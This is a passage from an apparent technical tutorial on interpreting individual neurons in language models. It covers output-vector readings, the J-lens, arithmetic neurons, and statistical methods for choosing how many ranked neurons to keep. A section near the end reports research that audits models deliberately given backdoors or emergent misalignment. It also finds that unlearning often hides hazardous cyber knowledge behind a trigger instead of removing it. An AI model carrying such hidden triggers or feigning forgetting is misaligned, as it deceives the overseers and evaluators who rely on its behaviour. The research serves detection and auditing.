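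Explaining how a model produces a behaviour requires evidence of control, and attributing the behaviour to particular neurons also requires evidence of localisation. A predictive ranking can still supply candidates for those tests. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that were active almost only on French text, then set them to zero. Zeroing one such neuron in a model with 70 million parameters raised the prediction loss on French by 8 per cent and barely affected other languages, but in a model with 6.9 billion parameters it raised the loss on French by only 0.2 per cent.

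## Finding and reading neurons from their weight vectors

Gradient rankings and classifiers start from activations, so the neurons they find depend on which prompts the researchers chose, whereas a neuron's weight vectors are the same on every prompt. The output vector fixes the direction in which the neuron can push the residual stream, and researchers can often work out what that direction means without labelled examples.

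### From an output vector to a list of tokens

The unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply this matrix, *U*, directly to a neuron's output vector, *w*:

token scores = *Uw*

Each score is the dot product of *w* with one token's vector. Apart from the final rescaling of the stream, the score is how much one unit of activation directly changes that token's logit. Only the differences between scores matter, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

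Mor Geva and colleagues popularised this way of reading neurons in two papers from 2021 and 2022, which found that many output vectors promote groups of related tokens. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) applied it to neurons already found to matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The paper lists the ten number tokens that each output vector favoured most, next to the pattern of prompts that activated the neuron. Some neurons that clearly affected the answers fitted none of the paper's categories, so a neuron can matter without being easy to read.

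Suppose a model has a stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, and one of its neurons has the output vector (−1, 0.5, −0.5).

| Token | Token's vector in the unembedding matrix | Score of the output vector | Change in logit at an activation of −2.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | (2, 0, 1) | −2.5 | +6.6 |
| "Mary" | (1, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "the" | (0, 1, −1) | +1.0 | −2.6 |

This neuron can strongly promote "John", although it looks like a neuron that promotes "the" from its scores alone. If its gate input is 2 and its up input is −1.5, as in the example at the start, its activation is −2.64. It then promotes "John" by subtracting 2.64 times its output vector.

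### When the reverse of the vector is what counts

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a real example. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it adds "John" in two unrelated facts, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −*w*. A researcher would miss the neuron's link to "John" by reading only the top tokens of *w*, or by relying on an automated description of the texts that activate the neuron, which does not mention John.

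Such a neuron can still have small positive activations, because a slightly negative gate input reverses the sign. It is therefore more useful to check the activation's sign when the gate input is well above zero than to check whether it is ever positive. This generally requires running the model on some text, but the weights can provide a hint. If the gate and up vectors point in nearly opposite directions, the up input will usually be negative when the gate is open.

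Some researchers treat each neuron's two signs as separate units, or "poles", which would give Llama-3.1-8B 917,504 poles. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job. That figure needs a separate test, which *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced as a next step.

### Taking later layers into account

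Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix leaves out the effect of every layer in between. This matters little for a neuron in the last layer, but later layers may respond to a vector from the middle of the network by writing something quite different. Attention may also carry the vector to later positions.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to account for this. For each layer, they proceed as follows:

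1. They run the model on a thousand prompts that resemble its pre-training text.
2. They use backpropagation to find how a very small change to the stream at one position would change the final stream, both there and at every later position. The resulting matrix of slopes is called a Jacobian.
3. They average these matrices over all the positions and prompts, which gives a single matrix *J* for the layer.

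They developed the lens to read the stream itself, but Shone and Dunlap use it on output vectors. In its simplest form, again without the final rescaling, the calculation is

token scores = *UJw*

Suppose another neuron in the three-token model has the output vector (0, 0, 1). Its direct scores are 1 for "John", 0 for "Mary" and −1 for "the". But if later layers usually add 2 to the second coordinate in response, *Jw* is (0, 2, 1), and the scores become 1 for "John", 4 for "Mary" and 1 for "the". Going by the direct scores, we would label this a "John" neuron, although its main effect is to promote "Mary".

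The J-lens is closely related to the attribution scores used for ranking, but it averages the slope over many prompts instead of using the slope on one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average to separate what a vector generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one context. But opposite effects in different contexts then cancel, as they do with signed attribution scores.

The lens also gives noisy, mostly uninterpretable output in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It can name only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it. Its averages come from running the model on text, so it doesn't rely on the weights alone, but researchers don't have to label that text or choose a behaviour in advance.

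Part of the noise comes from a few token positions with erratic gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations at each layer, compute a separate Jacobian for each group, and learn a weight for each. In practice this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. They also use the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind RelP, in the backward passes. The improved lens was better at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary. By late November 2026 there were enough such methods for mischief (2026) to draw a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*. The logit lens is the original method, which multiplies the residual stream directly by the unembedding matrix.

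### How often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This differs from the usual objection to analysing individual neurons, which is that many of them respond to unrelated inputs.

The "John" neuron shows how both observations can be true. Someone who sorted its inputs by topic would call it polysemantic, because password crackers and Gospels have little in common. But its contribution is the same in both contexts, and it makes sense for the model to use one neuron for a name that many facts share.

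The claim is only about concepts promoted "at once". A neuron can promote one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, but it adds only one of them at a time. The result also depends on which concepts the J-lens can express and on how one separates related concepts from unrelated ones. It weakens the argument that neurons' contributions are too mixed to interpret, but it doesn't show that 99 per cent of neurons have a single meaning.

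Shone and Dunlap also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. For example, a vector that promotes "John" from layer 28 should usually do the same when added at layer 20. Researchers can therefore compare output vectors from different layers directly, and can search most of the network for neurons that write in a given direction.

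This is in some tension with the reason for using a J-lens, which has a different matrix at each layer to correct for changes in how the model represents things. The two are compatible if the changes are gradual and greatest at the ends of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues find different behaviour there, with noisy readings in the early layers and a shift in the last few from abstract concepts to the token the model is about to produce.

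### Selecting neurons that write to a chosen subspace

Reading the output vectors of all 458,752 neurons would be slow, and some behaviours have no obvious token to look for. Researchers can instead find the part of the residual stream that carries the relevant information and keep the neurons that write to it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to find the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Shilov and colleagues later recovered 17 of them with gradients.

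Their prompts included questions such as "What is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. They began with distributed alignment search, a method that learns a small subspace of the stream, meaning a few directions out of the 4,096, whose contents determine one step of the computation. If *R* is a matrix with those directions as its columns, and *h* and *h*′ are the streams on the original and counterfactual prompts, the method replaces *h* with

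*h* + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*′ − *R*ᵀ*h*)

This replaces the values along the chosen directions with the counterfactual values and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. Training adjusts *R* until the swap changes the answer in the intended way. For example, if the subspace holds the starting month, copying its values from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October.

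At the last position, this worked almost perfectly just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer worked nearly every time. The MLP of layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

Feucht and colleagues then scored each of that layer's neurons by how much of its output vector lies in the answer subspace:

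alignment = length of the part of *w* inside the subspace ÷ length of *w*

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only to the subspace, and 0 means it writes nothing to it. They kept neurons that scored above 0.4. The subspace for addition had 16 of the 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. But at a score of 0.4, only 16 per cent of the vector's squared length lies inside the subspace, so these neurons may also write information unrelated to the sum.

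The method trains an edit until it succeeds, which is one reason for caution. Wang and Veitch's experiments with attention heads showed that optimised edits can succeed in places with no special role in the behaviour. The ablations are better evidence, because the neurons were not selected for their effect on accuracy. Accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent when Feucht and colleagues set the 28 neurons to zero, but only to 86 per cent when they instead set all the other neurons in the layer to zero. The second result shows that the 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to this task, but every other MLP layer was still running, so they are not sufficient by themselves.

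### What the 28 addition neurons compute

To count forward in months or weekdays, the model first does ordinary addition rather than wrapping around after 12 months or 7 days. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to "February".

The best evidence for the intermediate sum comes from patching between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from a question about months into a prompt such as "3 + 5 =", the model usually gave the number that the theory predicts, and never a month. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the answer was either the expected sum or, oddly, the sum plus 100. When the model had answered the months question wrongly, the correct sum still appeared in 63 per cent of patches. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching showed that it had computed the correct sum, 30.

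The neurons represent the sum as angles on several circles. On a circle with period 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share an angle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which gives these angles on four of the circles:

| Period | Remainder of 22 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |

The model also uses periods of 50 and 100. Each of the 28 neurons belongs to one period. Its activation rises and falls with that period as the sum increases, and its output vector points into the plane of the matching circle. Each neuron in a period's group adds its output vector, scaled by its activation, and the combined vector points to the correct angle. Most of these neurons therefore don't represent a particular answer, and the sum can be read only from the whole group.

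Longer periods distinguish 22 from 2 and 42, while shorter ones distinguish it from its neighbours. For example, 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Two neurons handle the period-2 circle, one active for odd sums and the other for even ones. Setting these two neurons to zero moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

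These two neurons are a second example of the sign problem. Their output vectors point in almost exactly the same direction within the answer subspace, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. But the activation of the "even" neuron is always negative, so the two neurons push the stream in opposite directions, even though someone comparing only their weights would conclude that they do the same thing.

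A neuron's input weight vectors help explain how it can respond to a sum. In one neuron with period 5, the gate input is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up input is large when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Multiplying the two makes the neuron respond to particular combinations, such as six hours after 15:00. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, the gate and up vectors each respond to a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In the others, and in all 28 on plain addition, both vectors respond to both numbers.

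A list of top tokens would be a poor guide to these neurons, because the same output vectors help produce "14" after one prompt and "February" after another. Selecting by subspace avoids this problem, but it needs a guess about what the model computes, hundreds of suitable prompts and a separate round of training. It can also miss neurons. Most of the drop from 95 to 86 per cent came from sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

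### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If a neuron adds a readable vector under recognisable conditions, people should be able to use it without training anything. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings of their output vectors.

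The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is a reasonable result for a method that needs no labels, though a trained classifier is probably the better choice when labels are available. For steering, where researchers add a vector to the residual stream to change what the model writes, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

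Detection uses a neuron's activation, which depends on its gate and up vectors, while steering uses only its output vector. Steering adds this vector whether or not the neuron would have fired, so it has the same limitation as other edits when used as evidence about the unedited model.

### Comparing a finetuned model with its base

Weight vectors are especially useful when researchers have two versions of a model. Finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 2,760 of layer 28 in one version corresponds to the same neuron in the other. Researchers can compare each neuron's three vectors across the two versions and look at the neurons that changed most. If a gate vector has turned by 20 degrees and the output vector by only 1 degree, finetuning has mainly changed when the neuron fires and barely changed what it adds.

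Shone and Dunlap made this neuron-by-neuron comparison on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, so they behaved normally until a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A third group had undergone subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it.

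They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pre-training. This makes the comparison easier to interpret, because researchers can often read a changed neuron's meaning in the base model. The comparison also helped an auditor who didn't know which hidden behaviours had been planted in a model to find them.

They then applied the method to unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. The models came from public experiments on WMDP-cyber, a set of test questions about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge but leave it in the model. The methods whose effect generalised worked much like a backdoor, with the hazardous topic as the trigger. A low score on the test questions is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

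Other researchers compare the two models' activations. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI study of emergent misalignment that began by selecting the sparse-autoencoder features whose activations differed most before and after finetuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then finetune the autoencoder as well to see how its features change.

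Each approach can miss changes that the other would find. Comparing activations requires prompts on which the models differ. An auditor looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger may have no such prompt, but can still inspect the changed weights. If finetuning leaves a neuron's weights the same but changes the inputs it receives from an earlier layer, the neuron can behave very differently. Comparing activations would reveal this, but comparing that neuron's weights would not. Finetuning may also change many neurons very slightly, and a list of the largest changes will not show the combined effect.

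### Readable vectors that do nothing

A neuron's output vector shows what the neuron would add to the residual stream, but not which prompts activate it. Activation depends on both the neuron's input weights and the residual stream, which differs from prompt to prompt. A neuron whose output vector clearly promotes "John" may still be inactive on every prompt about the Gospels.

Even an active neuron often has little influence. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. So for most tokens, we can learn very little about the prediction from the meaning of a given neuron's output vector.

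A large activation may also fail to change the answer. If "John" is 10 logits behind the leading token, a neuron that raises its logit by 1 increases its probability from about 0.005 to 0.012 per cent, and the model will almost certainly write the same word. Later layers can cancel the neuron's contribution on a particular prompt, even if the J-lens shows a strong effect on average. Researchers who find a promising neuron by its weights therefore still have to measure its activation on the prompts they care about and ablate it there.

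## Deciding how many of the ranked neurons to keep

A ranking puts all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B in order but doesn't show how many to keep. Some researchers keep ten neurons and others keep thousands, and much of the difference comes from how they choose the cutoff. They may fix the number in advance, set a minimum score, look for a bend in a curve, keep enough neurons to account for a certain share of the behaviour, add neurons until the model's answer changes, or keep only neurons that do better than chance.

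### Fixed numbers and score cut-offs

The simplest method is to keep the same number or percentage of neurons for every behaviour. This makes the sets easy to compare, but it assumes that every behaviour involves about the same number of neurons. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the top 0.5 per cent for each of seven tasks, including law exams, medical questions and translation. They also tried 0.3 and 1 per cent, and found that task-specific neurons stood out most clearly at around 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B this came to 5,570 units, or 0.5 per cent of about 1.1 million, so they seem to have counted each neuron's gate and up inputs separately and included attention units.

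Setting those units to zero reduced Llama's accuracy to almost nothing on all seven tasks. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, accuracy fell from 83 per cent to 0. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the model had apparently stopped giving valid answers, and the set probably included units that are necessary for any task. Of the 5,570 units, 2,055 were on the lists for all seven tasks. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy barely changed when the researchers suppressed the top 100 units, but it fell clearly as they increased the number from 100 to 1,000. In those models, 0.5 per cent is more than 8,000 units.

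A score cut-off lets the number of neurons kept vary with the behaviour, but it relies on scores being accurate and comparable between tasks. Arora and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 per cent, which kept 257 neurons for the question about Dallas. If the scores were shares of a single total, at most 200 could pass. More can pass because a neuron often works through another neuron in a later layer, and the same effect is counted in both scores.

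Onami and colleagues avoid score cut-offs because a suitable value may depend on the task. A cut-off also doesn't guarantee that the chosen set reproduces the behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used a cut-off when studying sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong reading. For one type of sentence, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.20.

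### A bend in the curve

Researchers can instead measure the effect of larger and larger sets and stop where the effect levels off, assuming that the remaining neurons do something more general. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues did this for knowledge about different cultures in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The table shows Gemma-3-12B's percentage accuracy as they masked more of the top-ranked neurons. BLEnD and CulturalBench test cultural knowledge. For comparison, the table also includes CommonsenseQA and QNLI, which tests whether the model can tell if a sentence answers a question.

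| MLP neurons selected | Units masked, including attention | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| Top 1% | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Top 2% | 15,426 | 36.4 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| Top 3% | 22,770 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 65.2 |

Masking the top 1 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy by 26 points on BLEnD and 5 on CommonsenseQA. Masking the next 1 per cent lowered it by a further 2 and 3 points, so Yamamoto and colleagues kept 1 per cent. The comparison tasks make this decision more convincing, because accuracy can also level off for uninteresting reasons. For example, BLEnD has four answer options, so accuracy is unlikely to fall far below 25 per cent however many neurons they mask.

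Some curves have no real bend. If the effect grows with the square root of the number of neurons, the plot has the same shape whether its horizontal axis ends at 100 or at 10,000. Someone who sees a bend a tenth of the way along would keep 10 neurons from the first plot and 1,000 from the second.

A percentage chosen for one model may also be wrong for another. When Yamamoto and colleagues used the same thresholds in Llama-3.1-8B, masking the selected neurons lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 25 points, so those neurons supported much more than cultural knowledge.

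*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) used random neurons as a comparison to decide how many ranked neurons to keep. The researchers masked between 5 and 100 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B on tasks such as rating how toxic a text is. Masking the top 10 made the model's ratings agree much less with human ratings but hardly changed its accuracy on general science questions. Masking 30 or more neurons lowered that accuracy substantially even when the neurons were random, so the researchers kept the top 10.

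### A target share, or a changed answer

Researchers using a target share add neurons until the set reproduces, say, 85 per cent of the behaviour. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in using this figure for circuits in protein models, which predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein. They then removed neurons from the circuit's MLP layers and found that keeping about 3 per cent per layer was enough to maintain faithfulness of around 80 per cent.

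The choice of faithfulness target can change the result of a comparison between models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a model trained to resist adversarial inputs with an ordinary one on indirect object identification. Both needed the same number of connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness, but the resistant model needed substantially fewer to reach 90 and 95 per cent, because the ordinary model's faithfulness curve had levelled off.

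Another option is to keep only enough neurons to flip the model's answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small models "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (the correct answer is "Scar"). Yavuz selected 12 neurons in each model and copied in their activations from a question about who the main character is, which made the models prefer "Simba". The smallest subset of the 12 that still did this had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B.

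Flipping the model's answer is an easy criterion to understand, but the number of neurons it takes depends on how far ahead the original answer was. If each neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.5, overturning a lead of 1.2 takes 3 neurons and a lead of 6.2 takes 13. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found the same pattern with a classifier that used 9,216 of BERT's internal values to recognise AI-written text. Patching fewer than 1 per cent of those values changed the classification of 8.15 per cent of texts from Cohere's model, on which the classifier had been 90.5 per cent accurate, but only 1.07 per cent of texts from LLaMA, on which it had been 98.6 per cent accurate.

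### Binary search over the number kept

To find the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that reaches a target, a researcher could test every size from 1 to 458,752. Binary search needs only about 19 tests. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used it to look for the smallest circuit with at least 80 per cent of a model's performance, searching between one connection and 5 per cent of them. It works as follows:

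1. Start with a size that fails the test, such as 0, and a size that passes, such as all the neurons.
2. Test the size halfway between them.
3. If it passes, make it the new upper limit. If it fails, make it the new lower limit.
4. Repeat until the limits differ by one neuron, and keep the upper one.

This search finds the smallest size only if the test is monotonic, meaning that once a set passes, every larger set passes too. But adding a neuron can lower faithfulness, for example when that neuron suppresses the behaviour. In this invented example, the target faithfulness is 0.80 and the search runs from 0 to 16 neurons.

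| Neurons kept | Faithfulness | Result | When the search tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | Fails | Never |
| 5 | 0.83 | Passes | Never |
| 8 | 0.76 | Fails | First |
| 10 | 0.79 | Fails | Third |
| 11 | 0.82 | Passes | Fourth |
| 12 | 0.84 | Passes | Second |

The binary search returns 11 neurons although 5 are enough. The sixth, seventh and eighth neurons lower faithfulness, so the test at 8 fails and the search then tries only larger sizes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that binary search guarantees only weak minimality, meaning that at least one neuron in the set is indispensable, in this case the eleventh.

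Searches that remove neurons have the same problem. Removing the top 20 neurons may change the model's prediction while removing the top 21 restores it, because each removal alters what the remaining components compute. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that two such searches failed their own checks for this reason, and that the failures did not show in the median results.

The curve is especially uneven for a single prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a circuit of ten connections may match the full model on one prompt by coincidence. Adding connections can then worsen the match on that prompt while improving it over prompts in general. Averaging over many prompts before searching reduces this problem.

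Researchers can instead test sizes that double each time, from 1, 2 and 4 up to the whole model. This takes 20 tests, about as many as binary search, and shows the shape of the whole curve. They can then test more sizes near the target and choose one that passes along with every larger size they tested.

### How many neurons pass by chance

A comparison with chance is meant to exclude neurons that rank highly only because of noise. Suppose a researcher tests each neuron for a difference in activation between true and false answers, and keeps those with a *p*-value below 0.001. This means that a neuron unrelated to truth has a one in a thousand chance of passing. Even if no neuron is related to truth, the expected number that pass is

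458,752 × 0.001 ≈ 459

This is more than twice the 200 or so neurons in the agreement circuit. If 600 neurons passed, chance alone could account for about three quarters of them.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent, each neuron would need a *p*-value below 0.05 / 458,752, or about 10⁻⁷. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) used this correction when comparing activations on original and AI-written prose. With 98,304 neurons and an overall significance level of 0.001, the threshold was about 10⁻⁸.

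The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons kept. For a limit of 10 per cent, the researcher finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.10 × *k* / 458,752, and keeps the *k* neurons with the smallest *p*-values. Keeping 1,000 neurons requires the thousandth-smallest *p*-value to be at most 0.00022, a level that about 100 unrelated neurons would reach by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which applies this correction to edits of prompts, recommends it for exploratory work because it is much less conservative than Bonferroni.

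A neuron can pass such a test without being important, because even a small difference becomes significant with enough texts. If a neuron's average activation differs between two groups of texts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the difference is about 0.7 standard errors with 100 texts in each group and about 7 with 10,000. The same effect would fail an uncorrected test in the smaller dataset and pass the Bonferroni correction in the larger one. The number of "significant" neurons therefore grows with the amount of data. To deal with this, the literary study ranked neurons by the size of the difference and analysed the top 500, so it again kept a fixed number.

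### Setting the cut with a null distribution

The formulas behind *p*-values make assumptions about the data that neurons may not meet. Researchers can avoid many of them by measuring what their own method finds when there is nothing to find. The resulting scores form a null distribution. One version, which *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses in a search for patterns in language models' failures, translates to neurons like this:

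1. Score every neuron using the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, using the same shuffle for every neuron, and score all the neurons again.
3. Record only the highest score that any neuron reached.
4. Repeat the shuffle until there are 999 of these maximum scores.
5. Keep the neurons whose real scores exceed the 50th highest maximum.

If no neuron is related to the labels, the chance that any passes is at most 5 per cent. The method accounts for correlations between neurons because using the same shuffle for all of them preserves those correlations. For attribution scores from prompt pairs, researchers can swap which answer counts as correct in a random half of the pairs, which reverses the sign of every neuron's score on those pairs.

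Taking the maximum also saves compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula for a *p*-value from *B* shuffles:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is about 0.01 for 100 shuffles. Testing each neuron separately with a Bonferroni correction would therefore need more than 9 million shuffles.

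The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with copies whose weights are random, which can be a much harder test than shuffling labels. In one experiment, classifiers used BERT's layers to predict whether a film review was positive. Every trained layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies. Much of the information in the words apparently survives passing through random layers. A neuron can therefore be related to the labels even if training gave it no role in the behaviour.

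The usual null distribution for a whole set comes from random sets of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random sets with the same number of connections. That is good evidence for the rankings but doesn't help to choose a size, since a circuit with twice as many connections would probably have passed too. Testing each addition is more useful for setting a cut. Suppose a researcher has kept 200 neurons, and the next 100 in the ranking raise faithfulness by 0.01. If adding 100 random neurons from the same layers often raises it by as much, there is little reason to go beyond 200.

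The difficulty of beating a random baseline also depends on how its neurons are chosen. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups only within each layer, so their baseline contained the same high-scoring neurons at the same depths, and only the grouping was random. That is harder to beat than a baseline of neurons drawn from the whole model, most of which do very little on any given prompt.

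### Choosing the cut on separate data

The top of a ranking contains neurons that matter, along with some whose estimated effects were high by chance in that sample. Among 458,752 neurons with no real effect and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will typically be about 4.7 standard errors above zero. On new prompts, that neuron's average will be close to zero. Researchers will therefore overestimate a set's effect if they measure it on the prompts they used for the ranking.

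Choosing the cut can cause the same bias. If researchers try 20 cuts and report the one with the best result, they have partly selected for noise, even if they ranked the neurons on other data. *Measurement Under Selection* similarly warns that an estimate of the share of false positives at a fixed threshold may not hold for a threshold chosen from the same data. The safest design uses separate sets of prompts for ranking the neurons, choosing the cut and measuring the final effect.

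Yamamoto and colleagues ranked neurons on separate questions but found the bend using the benchmarks they later reported results on. The bias is probably small here, because they chose the threshold using Gemma-3-12B alone and accuracy on BLEnD also fell by 21 to 30 points in the five other models. The risk is greater with small test sets, where a few unusual prompts can greatly change the number of neurons that appears best.

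### A threshold that no subset reached

Before the Lion King experiment, Yavuz ran a simpler one in which Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons, mainly by the effect of setting each to zero, and tested all 4,096 possible subsets. For each subset, Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the correct option and the other one.

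In the pilot, Yavuz planned to count a subset as effective if ablating it removed at least half the clean margin (the margin in the unchanged model), but none of the 4,096 subsets met this threshold. In the final version of the experiment, zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by only 27 per cent. Before collecting more data, Yavuz replaced the threshold with three new ones, set at 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the full group's effect, and reported that the original had failed.

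If the clean margin were 4.0, the original threshold would be a drop of 2.0. Zeroing the full group would lower the margin by 1.08, so half the group's effect would be a drop of 0.54. Both thresholds could be described as "half the effect", but no subset meets the original one and many meet the new one. The full group always meets a threshold set relative to its own effect, however small that effect is, so researchers who use a relative threshold also need to report the group's total effect.

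The intervention matters just as much. When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. A threshold of half the group's effect would then be close to zero. Zeroing the neurons would not produce an effective subset either if the criterion were a flip, since a 27 per cent drop leaves the correct option well ahead. The number of neurons the model needs is therefore defined only once the threshold, the metric and the intervention are specified.

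### Reporting the whole curve

Researchers can avoid relying on a single threshold by plotting the effect against the number of neurons kept, from one neuron to well past the cutoff. Readers can then apply a different threshold or see whether the result depends on a narrow range of sizes. Averages such as CPR and CMD don't show where the curve rises. A logarithmic axis for the number of neurons helps because the sizes of interest may range from 5 to 5,000.

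A second curve beside this one should show the results for random neurons from the same layers, with the same intervention and metric. Each size needs many random draws, and the plot should show their spread. Yavuz drew only one random group per question, which can mislead. When Yamamoto and colleagues masked 14,273 random neurons in Gemma-3-27B, accuracy on QNLI averaged 87.6 per cent over ten draws, close to the unchanged model's 91.4. But the standard deviation was 9.9 points, so a single draw could have made random masking look harmless or very damaging.

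## Searching for a smallest sufficient set

The top of a ranking usually includes neurons that aren't necessary for the behaviour. To shrink the group, researchers need a test of whether a smaller set is still sufficient and a method for searching among the smaller sets. Both choices affect which neurons they report.

### Three tests of sufficiency

Researchers have called a set of neurons "sufficient" for three different reasons:

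- The set preserves the behaviour when they ablate all other neurons. The 200 or so agreement neurons of Arora and colleagues come close to passing this test.
- The set preserves the behaviour when they ablate only the other neurons in the same layers. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups this way.
- Patching the set alone into the run on another prompt flips the answer, as when Yavuz made models prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

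Suppose the logit difference on a prompt is 5.0. Neuron A contributes 2.5, the other neurons in its layer 0.5, the neurons in all other layers 1.0, and attention 1.0. On the counterfactual prompt, A contributes nothing and the logit difference is −2.0. If these effects are additive, A fails one test and passes two.

| Test of A alone | Logit difference | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate all other neurons | 1.0 + 2.5 = 3.5 | At least 4.0 | Fails |
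| Ablate the other neurons in A's layer | 5.0 − 0.5 = 4.5 | At least 4.0 | Passes |
| Patch A into the counterfactual run | −2.0 + 2.5 = 0.5 | Above 0 | Passes |

The second test leaves every other layer running, and those layers may produce most of the behaviour. A passes the third test only because the other answer's lead was small. Passing the first test doesn't guarantee passing the second, because neurons in other layers may counteract the behaviour once they are running again.

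A set that flips the answer doesn't necessarily carry the new answer, because a flip can also come partly from disrupting the old one. In Yavuz's experiment, patching raised the new answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the old answer's by 3.7. Patching in values from an unrelated question also removed 85 to 92 per cent of the original margin in the median case, though results varied widely.

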